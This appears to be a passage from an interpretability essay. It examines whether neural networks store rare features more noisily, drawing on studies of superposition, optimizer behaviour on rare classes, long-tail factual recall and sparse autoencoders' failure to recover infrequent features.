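When a network has too few neurons for all its functions, it can compute some of them well or all of them roughly. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 functions. Each input feature was active 2 per cent of the time, with a random value between −1 and 1. For each feature, the network had to output the value if it was positive and zero otherwise.

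When trained to minimise squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features was about 100 per cent of the mean under squared error, but only 3 to 5 per cent under every higher exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8.

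In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. An active feature therefore leaked into the outputs of other features that shared its neurons. The network limited this leakage by shrinking all its outputs to about 81 per cent of their correct size.

Ignoring a function produces a few large errors, whereas sharing neurons produces many small ones. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as ten thousand of them, so training favors sharing neurons over ignoring a function even when sharing causes a great deal of leakage.

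An earlier version of this network seemed to compute more than 50 functions even under squared error. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced its advantage to a side effect of the architecture, which mixed other inputs into the target. Without the mixing, and with sparse inputs, the network did no better than one that computes half the functions and ignores the rest.

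The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues readily shared dimensions among features under squared error, but they only had to store them. Evidence that networks need few resources to store rare features is therefore weak evidence that they need few to compute them. Shi and colleagues caution, though, that a single task does not establish a general difference between storing and computing.

The experiment also did not test rarity, because all 100 features were equally frequent. If their frequencies had differed, a network that could compute only 50 functions would have had the lowest loss by ignoring the 50 rarest features. A higher exponent in the loss would protect rare features to some extent. If one feature is a thousand times rarer than another, its errors must be 32 times as large to contribute equally to a squared-error loss, but only 5.6 times as large with a fourth-power loss.

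It is an open question which of these outcomes log-loss comes closer to producing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report no run with log-loss, and no single exponent describes how it grows with error. For small errors in a logit, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, as the earlier formula showed. If the model misses a feature and puts the logit of the right token far too low, the loss grows only in proportion to the error. Missing a feature completely therefore adds less loss than it would under squared error, which favours ignoring rare features. But log-loss hardly increases when the logits of improbable tokens are slightly too high, which favours sharing as long as the leakage stays small.

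### Why rare features learn slowly

A network with enough room for a feature still has to learn it. Training repeatedly changes the weights along the gradient, the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a feature active on a share $p$ of them contributes to the gradient in proportion to $p$. In batches of a million tokens, the coffee shop feature is active in about one batch in a hundred, usually on a single token.

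Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the effect with a deliberately simple problem. Each class $k$ has its own weight $w_k$ and its own loss, $w_k^2/2$, and the total loss weights each class by its frequency $\pi_k$. After $t$ steps of size $\alpha$, plain gradient descent gives

$$w_k(t)=(1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k(0)$$

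The most common class limits the step size $\alpha$, because training becomes unstable if $\alpha$ is much larger than $1/\pi_1$. If French is the most common class, at 4 per cent, the largest safe step size is about 25. The model then learns French in one step, but takes about 28,000 steps to halve its error on the neighbourhood and 2.8 million to halve its error on the coffee shop.

Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Making all of a weight's gradients a million times smaller therefore leaves its updates unchanged. Kunstner and colleagues prove a related result for sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that uses only the gradient's sign. In a simple classification problem where each class has its own input, plain gradient descent with very small steps reduces the loss on class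 $k$ as $1/(\pi_k t)$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's frequency and $t$ is training time. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency.

Their experiments show a similar contrast. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens it had to predict into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. Plain stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. The same happened with handwritten digits when half the images belonged to ten large classes and the other half to about 10,000 classes of five images each.

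The digit experiment used the whole dataset at every step, so every update included every class. Small gradients alone can therefore slow the learning of rare classes.

Adam compensates only partly for infrequent gradients. Suppose a weight receives a gradient once every $n$ steps, always of the same size and sign. Adam divides its updates by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. That average is $n$ times smaller than if the gradient came at every step, so each gradient moves the weight $\sqrt n$ times as far. But gradients come only once in $n$ steps, so the weight's average speed is $1/\sqrt n$ of the full speed. A weight used only by the coffee shop feature, with $n=100$, would move at a tenth of the speed of one that gets a gradient in every batch. This estimate holds while $n$ is well below about a thousand, the number of steps the running average effectively covers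 under Adam's common settings. Beyond that, the speed falls in proportion to frequency, as in plain gradient descent.

That calculation assumes that each weight belongs to one feature. In superposition, a rare feature shares its weights with common ones, whose gradients dominate Adam's running average. Adam then divides the rare feature's gradient by a number determined mainly by the common features, which may remove much of the advantage. The proof by Kunstner and colleagues avoids this problem by giving every class its own input coordinate. They acknowledge that this setup favours sign descent.

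The classes that Kunstner and colleagues study are tokens to be predicted, not features of the text. Each token has its own output weights, so their results apply directly when the model has to produce an unusual shop name. The results are less informative about a rare feature that changes the probabilities of common words. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam may also help with rare rules in the middle layers, but they did not test this.

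### Accuracy on rare facts

Factual questions can show the combined effect of all these requirements in real models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the study found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the training text.

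*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same pattern in GPT-4 and Llama 2, with accuracy falling as entities became less popular. Even for the popular entities, GPT-4 answered only 48 per cent of general questions correctly, so low frequency was not the only cause of errors.

These figures describe older models, but later ones show the same pattern. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small model with public training text, on two standard sets of questions. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared often in the training text as when it was rare. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters wrote biographies, and a smaller share of its claims were correct when the person was rare. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reviewed the literature in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and concluded that larger models perform better on average but still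 fail on rare knowledge.

Small models can fail to learn rare facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that models with 163 million parameters could not reliably learn them from ordinary text, so the study had to add synthetic examples. Most of the subjects a model could learn about are not prominent ones. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that 99.7 per cent of the entities in Wikipedia fall outside its most prominent group.

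Part of the relationship between answer frequency and accuracy may have nothing to do with storage. When the nanochat test supplied a text with the information needed, so that the model did not have to remember the fact, accuracy still rose with the frequency of the answer, though more slowly. Frequent answers may be easier to guess, or questions about familiar things may be easier to understand.

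A wrong answer can also have several causes. The training data may have included too few examples of the fact, the model's parameters may encode more frequent facts instead, or the model may have stored the fact but read it too noisily to use it. Only the third would support the claim that networks store rare structure with more noise, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from the other two.

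## Whether language models store rare structure more noisily

A model's accuracy on rare facts cannot show whether it stored them noisily, so testing this requires looking inside the model. Tokens are the easiest features to examine because a language model's weights contain a separate vector for each token it can produce. A concept such as a coffee shop has no labelled vector and may not have its own vector.

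### Overlaps between tokens

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final activations by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues treated the tokens as features and the rows as their directions. They scaled every row to length 1 and measured the average squared overlap between two rows in models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, but the values were so noisy that the researchers did not fit a line to them.

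Their toy networks in strong superposition follow the same trend, but so do random directions, so the trend doesn't show that training packed the tokens well. Liu and colleagues also found that every row in each model had nonzero length, and concluded that the models represent every token. But the rows start out with random values, so even a token that never occurs in training can have a row with nonzero length.

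They then evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted the formula

$$L=\frac{C}{d^{\,a}}+L_0$$

Here $d$ is the width, $C$ and $a$ are the same for all models, and $L_0$ is a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The best fit was $a=0.91\pm0.04$, so doubling the width removes about 47 per cent of the loss that depends on width. Liu and colleagues also inferred an exponent of $0.88\pm0.06$ from published results for another family, Chinchilla. Their theory predicts an exponent of about 1 under strong superposition. However, the wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues expect limited depth to cause a similar amount of loss. The fitted exponent therefore combines the effects of width and depth, and a value near 1 is consistent with their theory but does not isolate the effect of overlaps.

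Neither measurement separates rare tokens from common ones. Liu and colleagues counted token frequencies, but they related frequencies, overlaps and row lengths to one another only in the toy networks.

The average overlap still provides some information about rare tokens, because it weights every pair of tokens equally and most tokens in a vocabulary are rare. Suppose a model has 768 dimensions, 50,000 tokens and an average squared overlap of 1/768, or 0.0013. If 5,000 of those tokens collapsed into nearly the same direction, the average would become almost nine times as large, and the increase would not shrink with width. The rough 1/width trend is therefore evidence against crowding on that scale. If only 500 tokens collapsed, the average would rise by 8 per cent, which would be hard to detect in noisy data.

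The toy model's rule implies that the tokens should not be crowded anyway. Under that rule, the number of well-separated features is about half the square of the width, or about 295,000 for a model with 768 dimensions. Liu and colleagues suggest that this spare capacity may help explain why language models represent all their tokens. It would not be enough for the hundreds of millions of concepts that a model might represent internally.

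Tokens are poor proxies for rare concepts in other ways too. Every token has its own row in the output matrix, whereas a concept inside the network gets space only if training allocates it. A coffee shop's name may consist of tokens that are each fairly common, so the matrix may not reflect the shop's rarity. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, even the rarest of 50,000 tokens appears about twice per million tokens, about 175 times as often as the coffee shop.

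Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition inside the network. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations and calculated each latent's share of the total activation. They took the exponential of the entropy of these shares as the effective number of features, then divided it by the number of neurons. In the small Pythia-70M model, this ratio peaked in the early layers. But a latent that fires on one token in a hundred million has almost no effect on the ratio. The ratio also can't show whether one feature is noisier than another, because it depends only on how activation is divided among latents.

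### Scarce examples and efficient packing

If rare tokens did turn out to have larger overlaps, the cause could be that the network packs them together because doing so costs little. Liu and colleagues derived the relevant cost from log-loss. Write $u_i$ for the output row of token $i$, and suppose that the final activations point exactly along $u_i$ whenever token $i$ should come next. When the overlaps are small, the part of the loss that depends on width is then approximately

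$$\frac12\,e^{-\lVert u_i\rVert}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right)^2$$

An overlap between two equally long rows raises the average loss over a text by an amount proportional to $(p_i+p_j)$, the sum of the two tokens' frequencies, times the square of the overlap. An overlap between two tokens that each appear once in a million raises the loss by one ten-thousandth as much as the same overlap between two that each appear once in a hundred. A network that has to allow some large overlaps should therefore put them between rare tokens.

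Rare tokens can also crowd together because training has not yet separated them. Write $h_t$ for the final activations at position $t$ and $q_t(v)$ for the probability that the model gives there to token $v$. Gradient descent moves the row for $v$ in the direction

$$\sum_t\bigl(\mathbf 1[v\text{ comes next at }t]-q_t(v)\bigr)\,h_t$$

The row for token $v$ moves towards the activations at positions where $v$ comes next, and slightly away from the activations at every other position. If a token never comes next, its row only moves away. Many such tokens have similarly low probabilities in every context, so their rows drift in about the same direction if the activations do not average out to zero. These rows end up close together even if the layer has plenty of unused room.

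Tokens can also have similar rows because they occur in similar contexts. Liu and colleagues point out that both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", which makes their rows more similar. This overlap reflects a real similarity in the text, and the model's predictions would get worse without it.

More data and more width should affect these causes differently:

| Cause of the overlap | More examples at the same width | More width at the same number of examples |
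|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Overlap falls | Little change |
| Packing in limited space | Little change | Overlap falls |
| Similar contexts | Overlap remains | Overlap remains |

A correlation between token frequency and overlap in a single trained model would not show why the representations of rare tokens overlap more. Rare tokens have fewer training examples, packing them together harms the model's performance less, and many are names or technical terms that appear in similar contexts. Any of these could cause the overlap, but only the second would support the claim that storing rare structure noisily is an efficient use of space.

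### When overlap helps a readout

In the toy models so far, features were active independently, so their overlaps could only disturb a readout. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on word combinations from real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network had to reconstruct this list after passing it through a narrow layer, usually of 200 to 1,000 dimensions.

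A network without a ReLU shows how overlap can help. When the narrow layer has enough dimensions to hold all the correlated patterns in the data, the best such network reads every feature exactly. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the values are measured from their averages, the reading splits into

$$x_i=\underbrace{\lVert w_i\rVert^2x_i}_{\text{own signal}}+\underbrace{(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,x_i}_{\text{supplied by other features}}$$

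The second term is the interference, which here exactly makes up for what the feature's own signal lacks. The squared lengths of all the directions add up to the number of dimensions, so with 800 dimensions and 10,000 words, an average word would supply only 8 per cent of its own reading, and related words would supply the rest. Real text fits only approximately into so few patterns, so some error remains.

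Prieto and colleagues found that their ReLU networks used the same mechanism. R², the share of a feature's variance that a readout explains, was above 0.5 for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames in ordinary text, but close to zero when each word was the only one in the input. The other words in the text improved the reading of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the samples that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false readings of the word.

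The abbreviation "mbar", a unit of air pressure, depended on context even more. Related words such as "barometric" improved its reading in every sample that contained it, but the network could not restore "mbar" in an unusual context. A coffee shop feature stored this way might be easy to read in a guide to its neighbourhood and almost impossible to read in a novel set elsewhere. Noise would then depend on the context as well as on the feature's frequency.

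Weight decay also favours this kind of sharing because it uses shorter directions. When features were independent, weight decay made Liu and colleagues' networks drop rare ones. If features are correlated, a network can keep some information about the rare features through directions it needs for common ones.

Prieto and colleagues also found differences between frequent and rare words. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout. The remaining 5,400 or so of the 10,000 words presumably fell short with either readout. The months of the year also separated from one another at smaller layer widths than the Roman numerals, which are rarer.

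This looks like evidence that networks store rarer words with more noise, but R² would fall with frequency even if the noise were the same for every word. For a feature that is either on or off, with frequency $p$ and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best linear readout has

$$R^2=\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)+\sigma^2}$$

If the noise variance is 0.005, a word present in 1 per cent of samples has an R² of 0.66, and one present in 0.1 per cent has an R² of 0.17. With 20 other active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the French feature would have an R² of 0.82 and the neighbourhood feature an R² of 0.0001, although interference disturbs both equally. A nonlinear readout can do better on the rare feature by setting weak readings to zero. So even if rarity had no effect on storage, we would expect a linear readout to work for the most frequent words and a nonlinear one to be needed for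 many of the rest.

The words that the networks restored badly still formed groups by meaning, even those with an R² below 0.3. In a layer with 200 dimensions, the scientific terms divided further into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. Prieto and colleagues explain that the network can place a word among related words before it has enough room to tell them apart. Similarly, a language model could represent that a text is about a San Francisco coffee shop without representing which one.

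These results come from networks that restore lists of words, not from models that predict text. Prieto and colleagues found similar groups in a small transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had already appeared, so it had to store every word, whether or not that word helped with prediction.

### Rare things without directions of their own

A language model may not need a separate direction for every rare thing it has learned. The strong feature hypothesis, in its fullest form, is that a network represents everything it uses in its computation as directions, each standing for one understandable feature. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) accepts that networks represent many features as directions but argues that this does not describe the whole computation.

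One of his examples is a network that represents three shapes in three colours. It needs only six directions, because it can represent a red circle by adding the directions for "red" and "circle". A sparse autoencoder with enough latents could still learn nine directions, one for each combination, even though the network never represents the combinations separately.

Olah infers from Claude's knowledge of small coffee shops that a great many features remain undiscovered. Smith objects that this kind of argument assumes a model can represent knowledge only by giving it a direction. If a model instead represents a shop by combining its neighbourhood, its type of business and parts of its name, a search for the shop's own direction will fail however sensitive the method is.

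By a rough calculation, 17 directions could be enough to give each of 129 million coffee shops a different combination of shared features. With the interference of about 0.09 that 20 active features cause in Gemma, a shared feature could take the values 0, ½ and 1, and a readout would confuse neighbouring values about 0.5 per cent of the time. Seventeen such features have $3^{17}$ combinations, or about 129 million. If their errors are independent, the readout would get at least one of the seventeen wrong on about 8 per cent of mentions. The network could reduce this rate by giving some of the shared features their own dimensions, since they are common enough to justify it.

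Composition has its own drawbacks. Each mention of a shop now activates many features instead of one, and these interfere with other active features. Combinations also become ambiguous when added together. A red circle and a blue square give the same sum as a blue circle and a red square, so a network that adds them in one set of activations cannot tell the two pairs apart. Transformers can partly avoid this because they have separate activations for each token.

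A network can also represent a rare item as a point on a continuous surface. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one city to another among the 1,000 largest in the US. A linear probe could read each city's map coordinates from the network's internal vectors, with an average R² of 0.98 on cities not used to train it. When the researchers kept only the coordinates in those vectors, the network's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 93 per cent. When they removed only the coordinates, it fell to 22 per cent.

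A model could use such coordinates for a coffee shop and every other place in the city. Noise in the coordinates would make the model confuse the shop with places near it, and this would affect famous and obscure places equally if they used the same code. The city network does not test that prediction, because its training pairs were not designed to make some cities much rarer than others. The model would also need something besides location to distinguish two shops on the same corner.

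Smith also argues that a system can contain knowledge without representing it explicitly anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of the results of a long search. The program must represent the decision at some point, but the reason for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Similarly, a language model that completes a coffee shop's address must raise the logit of the right street, which explicitly represents the answer. But the shop's name could produce that answer through many small effects in the weights, without a direction for the shop itself at any layer.

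Even without such a direction, the association between the shop and its street takes up space in the weights. Smith's argument also leaves open which account is right for any particular fact. One reader of Smith's essay pointed out that existing methods may be unable to distinguish a model without such features from one whose features people cannot interpret. Smith answered that a mechanism that has a clear function but does not fit the feature description would be evidence against the hypothesis. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong.

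If a model represents a coffee shop by combining features for its neighbourhood, coffee and parts of its name, a linear probe for the shop would give results much like those for a shop stored noisily. The probe could add up the directions for those features, but each feature is also active on many other texts, so the probe would produce false positives. Widening the layer would not remove them, because the features would be responding correctly to those texts.

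### Belief states in small transformers

With artificial text, we can know in advance what a good predictor has to represent. Suppose the process that generates the text is always in one of three hidden states, and each state gives different probabilities for the next token. The best predictor has to keep track of how likely each state is, given the tokens so far. These three probabilities are its belief state. They add up to 1, so every possible belief state is a point in a two-dimensional triangle, no matter how many different texts there are. A rare text also leads to a point in this triangle, so it doesn't need its own direction.

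*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) examines transformers trained on sequences from interacting hidden processes. After 50,000 training steps, a linear readout of the final activations reconstructed the belief about each of two processes with an R² of at least 0.998. Interventions on the activations showed that the models use these beliefs. But the R² was already at least 0.83 before training, so a linear readout can recover much of the variance in the beliefs even from a network with random weights.

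An average R² of 0.998 is also compatible with poor accuracy on rare beliefs. Suppose some beliefs occur on one token in a thousand and vary about as much as the others. If the readout did no better on them than guessing the average belief, they would lower R² by only 0.001. To find out whether rarer beliefs are noisier, we would need to group beliefs by frequency and measure the error in each group.

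A transformer can save space by representing independent parts of the world separately. Five independent processes with three states each have $3^5=243$ joint states, so a probability distribution over the joint states needs 242 dimensions, while five separate distributions need only ten in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that small transformers learn to split their activations into such parts early in training, even when this makes their predictions less accurate.

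The loss of accuracy suggests that a network could also get rare structure wrong through bias rather than noise. When the parts are not really independent, separate beliefs about them leave out the connections between them. If cafés usually close early and shops in a certain neighbourhood usually close late, a network could combine these two tendencies to predict the hours of any café there. For one café with unusual hours, the prediction would be consistently biased towards the usual combination, even if every belief were read without noise. Learning the exception would require an additional feature or an adjustment to the existing ones, and would reduce log-loss only when that café came up.

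### Varying frequency alone

The evidence from output matrices and word lists does not separate frequency from other differences between features. A direct test could use generated text about thousands of invented coffee shops. Each shop would have a random name and street, and every passage would have the same length and the same number of other facts. Each shop's frequency would also be chosen at random, from one token in a thousand to one in a million. Common and rare shops would then have equally informative names, and representing a shop would reduce log-loss by the same amount each time it mattered.

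The number of training examples is harder to control because it equals frequency multiplied by the length of the run. A shop mentioned once per thousand tokens reaches 1,000 mentions after a million tokens, while one mentioned once per million needs a billion. The experimenter could measure each shop after the same number of mentions, but the network would have trained for much longer by the time the rare shops reached that number. The run would therefore also have to continue until the noise for each shop stopped changing. Repeating the run at several network widths would show whether the remaining noise came from limited space.

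The readout needs equal treatment as well. Because the text is generated, the experimenter can produce 10,000 new passages about every shop, including the rarest, and use them to train equally good probes. The measurement should then compare two quantities for each shop:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{\text{average reading when present}-\text{average reading when absent}}{\text{standard deviation of the reading when absent}}$$

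Unlike R², this ratio doesn't fall merely because a feature is rare. The passages used to measure it should differ only in the shop they mention, so that differences in context aren't counted as differences in storage. The comparison should include linear, thresholded and joint readouts, since one may recover a feature accurately where another gives a noisy estimate. Shi and colleagues also distinguish evidence that a feature is readable from evidence that the network uses it. An experimenter could test for use by replacing one shop's direction with another's and checking whether the predicted street changes.

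A second set of runs could multiply the loss on the street names of rare shops by a thousand. The shops would then influence training more without appearing or interfering more often. If their readings became clearer, that would mean the network had previously given them less space because they contributed little to the loss.

If rare shops have lower ratios only until they have been mentioned enough times, the cause is too little training on them. If their ratios stay lower but rise to match those of common shops in wider layers, the network is saving space by storing rare shops more noisily, as the third step of the argument predicts. Equal ratios at every frequency would count against that step, at least for features of this kind. The experimenter would also have to check whether the shops have separate directions. Shops with random names and streets have little structure in common, so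 another version of the text should give them shared neighbourhoods, styles and owners.

Testing at the coffee shop's assumed frequency would take more computing power. At one mention per hundred million tokens, 1,000 mentions require training on 100 billion tokens. A small model could be trained on that much text, but it might store the shop differently from a large model because its width is limited.

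## Why sparse autoencoders find common features first

In generated text about invented coffee shops, a researcher knows which features to look for and can train a probe for each one. Nobody has a list of the features to look for in a real language model, so researchers use sparse autoencoders, which learn directions from unlabelled activations. An autoencoder can miss a rare feature because a latent for it hardly improves the training objective, because the training data contain too few examples of it, or because interference from other features hides it. The first two problems can occur even if the model stores the feature perfectly.

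### The training objective

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the value of each latent from the activations $h$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from those values. In the version that Anthropic described in April 2024, they are

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

and training minimises the average over tokens of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert$$

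Here $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $W_{d,i}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the total activity of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. In a one-layer test model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active latents from about 100 to 20, while the normalised squared error rose from 0.03 to 0.13.

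Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $a$ to the activations on a share $p$ of tokens, and no existing latent rebuilds any part of that vector. Without a latent of its own, the feature adds $a^2$ to the loss whenever it is active. With a latent that has the right direction and value $f$, it adds $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$. The latent therefore reduces the average loss by

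$$p\,(a-\lambda/2)^2\;\le\;p\,a^2$$

The sparsity penalty makes every reading too low by $\lambda/2$, and giving a latent to a feature weaker than that does not reduce the loss. Anthropic scaled activations to an average length of $\sqrt d$ and suggested a $\lambda$ of about 5. In a layer as wide as Gemma's, the average length would be 48 and the cut-off 2.5, or about 5 per cent of that length. The cut-off is the same for common and rare features, so the penalty does not in itself work against rare ones, whose disadvantage comes from the factor $p$.

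### What a latent for a rare feature is worth

An autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, so a latent that represents a rare feature can't also be used to reduce the error in another way, such as by splitting a common feature. Suppose French adds slightly different vectors to the activations in news reports and in recipes. One latent can reconstruct only an average of the two vectors, but two latents can reconstruct each correctly. The split does not increase the sparsity penalty, because only one of the two latents is active at a time.

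If the common feature has length $A$ and frequency $P$, and the split removes a share $s$ of its squared length, the error falls by $P s A^2$. This equals the most that a latent for the rare feature could save when

$$s=\frac{p\,a^2}{P A^2}$$

If a neighbourhood feature fires on one token in a million and an equally strong common feature fires on 1 per cent of tokens, $s$ is one ten-thousandth. This equals the error left when two variants of the common feature each differ from their average by 1 per cent of its length. Separating two directions about one degree apart therefore reduces the loss as much as learning the feature for a San Francisco neighbourhood. For the coffee shop feature, the same is true of two directions about a tenth of a degree apart.

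A rare feature's direction could be longer, but hardly by enough to make up for its rarity. The neighbourhood's direction would have to be 100 times as long for its latent to be worth as much as the common feature's. The 2.4-fold lengthening considered earlier would make a latent only about six times as valuable. In practice the value is also lower than $pa^2$, because latents for San Francisco or for city districts would already reconstruct part of the neighbourhood's vector.

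The objective also doesn't depend on how a feature affects the model's predictions. If two features have the same frequency and length, they count equally, even if one completely changes the model's answer and the other has no effect on it. Olah and colleagues at Anthropic suggested adding terms based on how much each latent appears to affect the language model's loss. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, this produced latents that looked about as good as the usual ones, but they did not consider the trial conclusive.

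### How many examples a latent gets

Even with an unlimited number of latents, an autoencoder needs examples of a feature to learn its direction. Anthropic's default was 200,000 training steps with 2,048 or 4,096 activations each, which comes to at most about 820 million. Other runs are shorter. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used 100 million tokens for their main experiments. The expected number of examples depends on the length of the run:

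| Training activations | Neighbourhood | Coffee shop | One token in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 820 million | 820 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 80 | 8 |

We can estimate how many examples are enough. Suppose someone could pick out all $n$ tokens on which the feature is active, average their activations and subtract the average over all tokens. If $k$ other features of the same strength are active each time, in random directions, their contributions partly cancel. The cosine of the angle between the result and the true direction is then about

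$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k/n}}$$

With 20 other active features, eight examples give a cosine of 0.53, 80 give 0.89 and 820 give 0.99. An autoencoder can do better by first accounting for the features it has already learned, but it also has the harder task of finding which tokens belong together. By this estimate, an ordinary run has plenty of examples of the neighbourhood, so the low value of a latent is the more likely obstacle. For the coffee shop, the low value of a latent and the shortage of examples are both obstacles.

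Common rules for handling inactive latents can make rare features even harder to learn. Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million samples. Under this rule, a perfect latent for the coffee shop would be counted as dead about 90 per cent of the time. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) reset every latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, which is ten times the frequency of the neighbourhood feature. He acknowledged that this stopped his set-up from learning truly rare features.

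### Interference in the encoder

An autoencoder's encoder is a one-step readout with a threshold, so it produces the false alarms calculated earlier, such as four for every true mention of the coffee shop. Training would then adjust the coffee shop latent mostly on tokens unrelated to the shop. Errors on those tokens would tend to raise the latent's threshold or weaken its output, which could stop it from firing for the shop too.

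This obstacle does depend on how the model stores the feature. If rare features had larger overlaps than common ones, their latents would have more false alarms, and the autoencoder would miss them partly because of noisy storage, as in the argument about rare structure.

Each possible cause also has a different remedy. More latents should help if rare features are missing because their latents reduce the training loss too little, and more data should help if there are too few examples. If interference is the problem, neither would be enough without a wider layer or a better encoder.

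### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence from a large language model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the name of a concept, such as the physicist Richard Feynman, and recorded the five most active latents. An automated system described each latent, and a person judged whether any description matched the concept. Concepts that appeared less often in the training data were less likely to have a matching latent, and finding them required a larger dictionary.

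The model could list all the London boroughs, but even the autoencoder with 34 million latents had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Larger dictionaries tended to have features for rarer concepts. We would expect this if rare features were left out because of their low value, since a larger dictionary has latents left over once the more valuable uses are taken.

But the study doesn't separate how useful a latent is from how many training examples it gets, since frequency determines both. The larger autoencoders may also have trained on more data, because Anthropic's practice was to set the number of training steps by scaling laws. A borough without a latent among the top five might have had a weaker one, or the model might have represented the borough by a combination of other features. Later studies avoided this uncertainty by generating activations from known features.

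### As many latents as features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. In one version, every feature fired on 0.625 per cent of samples. In the other, frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The features were independent, and their strengths followed the same distribution whatever their frequency.

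The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and a target of 20 active latents. They used four common designs:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest readings for each sample and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK does the same across a whole batch, so some samples can have more active latents than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, each of which has to rebuild the activations without the latents outside it. This encourages the smallest group to represent general features.

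The researchers measured recovery by comparing each true direction with the most similar latent direction. In the equal-frequency version, they counted how many of BatchTopK's matches had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
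| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When features occurred with unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. Matryoshka recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

A few features account for most firings, so an autoencoder can score high on explained variance while missing most features. With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all firings, and the most common 43 per cent account for about 99 per cent. An autoencoder that ignored the rarer half would lose very little explained variance.

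In this experiment, the activations stored rare features just as well as common ones, so noisier storage cannot explain why the autoencoders missed the rare ones.

Low frequency cannot be the whole explanation either. In the equal-frequency version, each feature fired about 6,250 times per million samples, yet three of the four designs recovered almost none of the features while still explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. Interference probably contributed, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce noise of about 0.45 in a reading that should be 0 or 1. With a threshold of ½, even a latent with exactly the right direction would fire falsely on about 13 per cent of samples, or roughly 20 times for every true firing.

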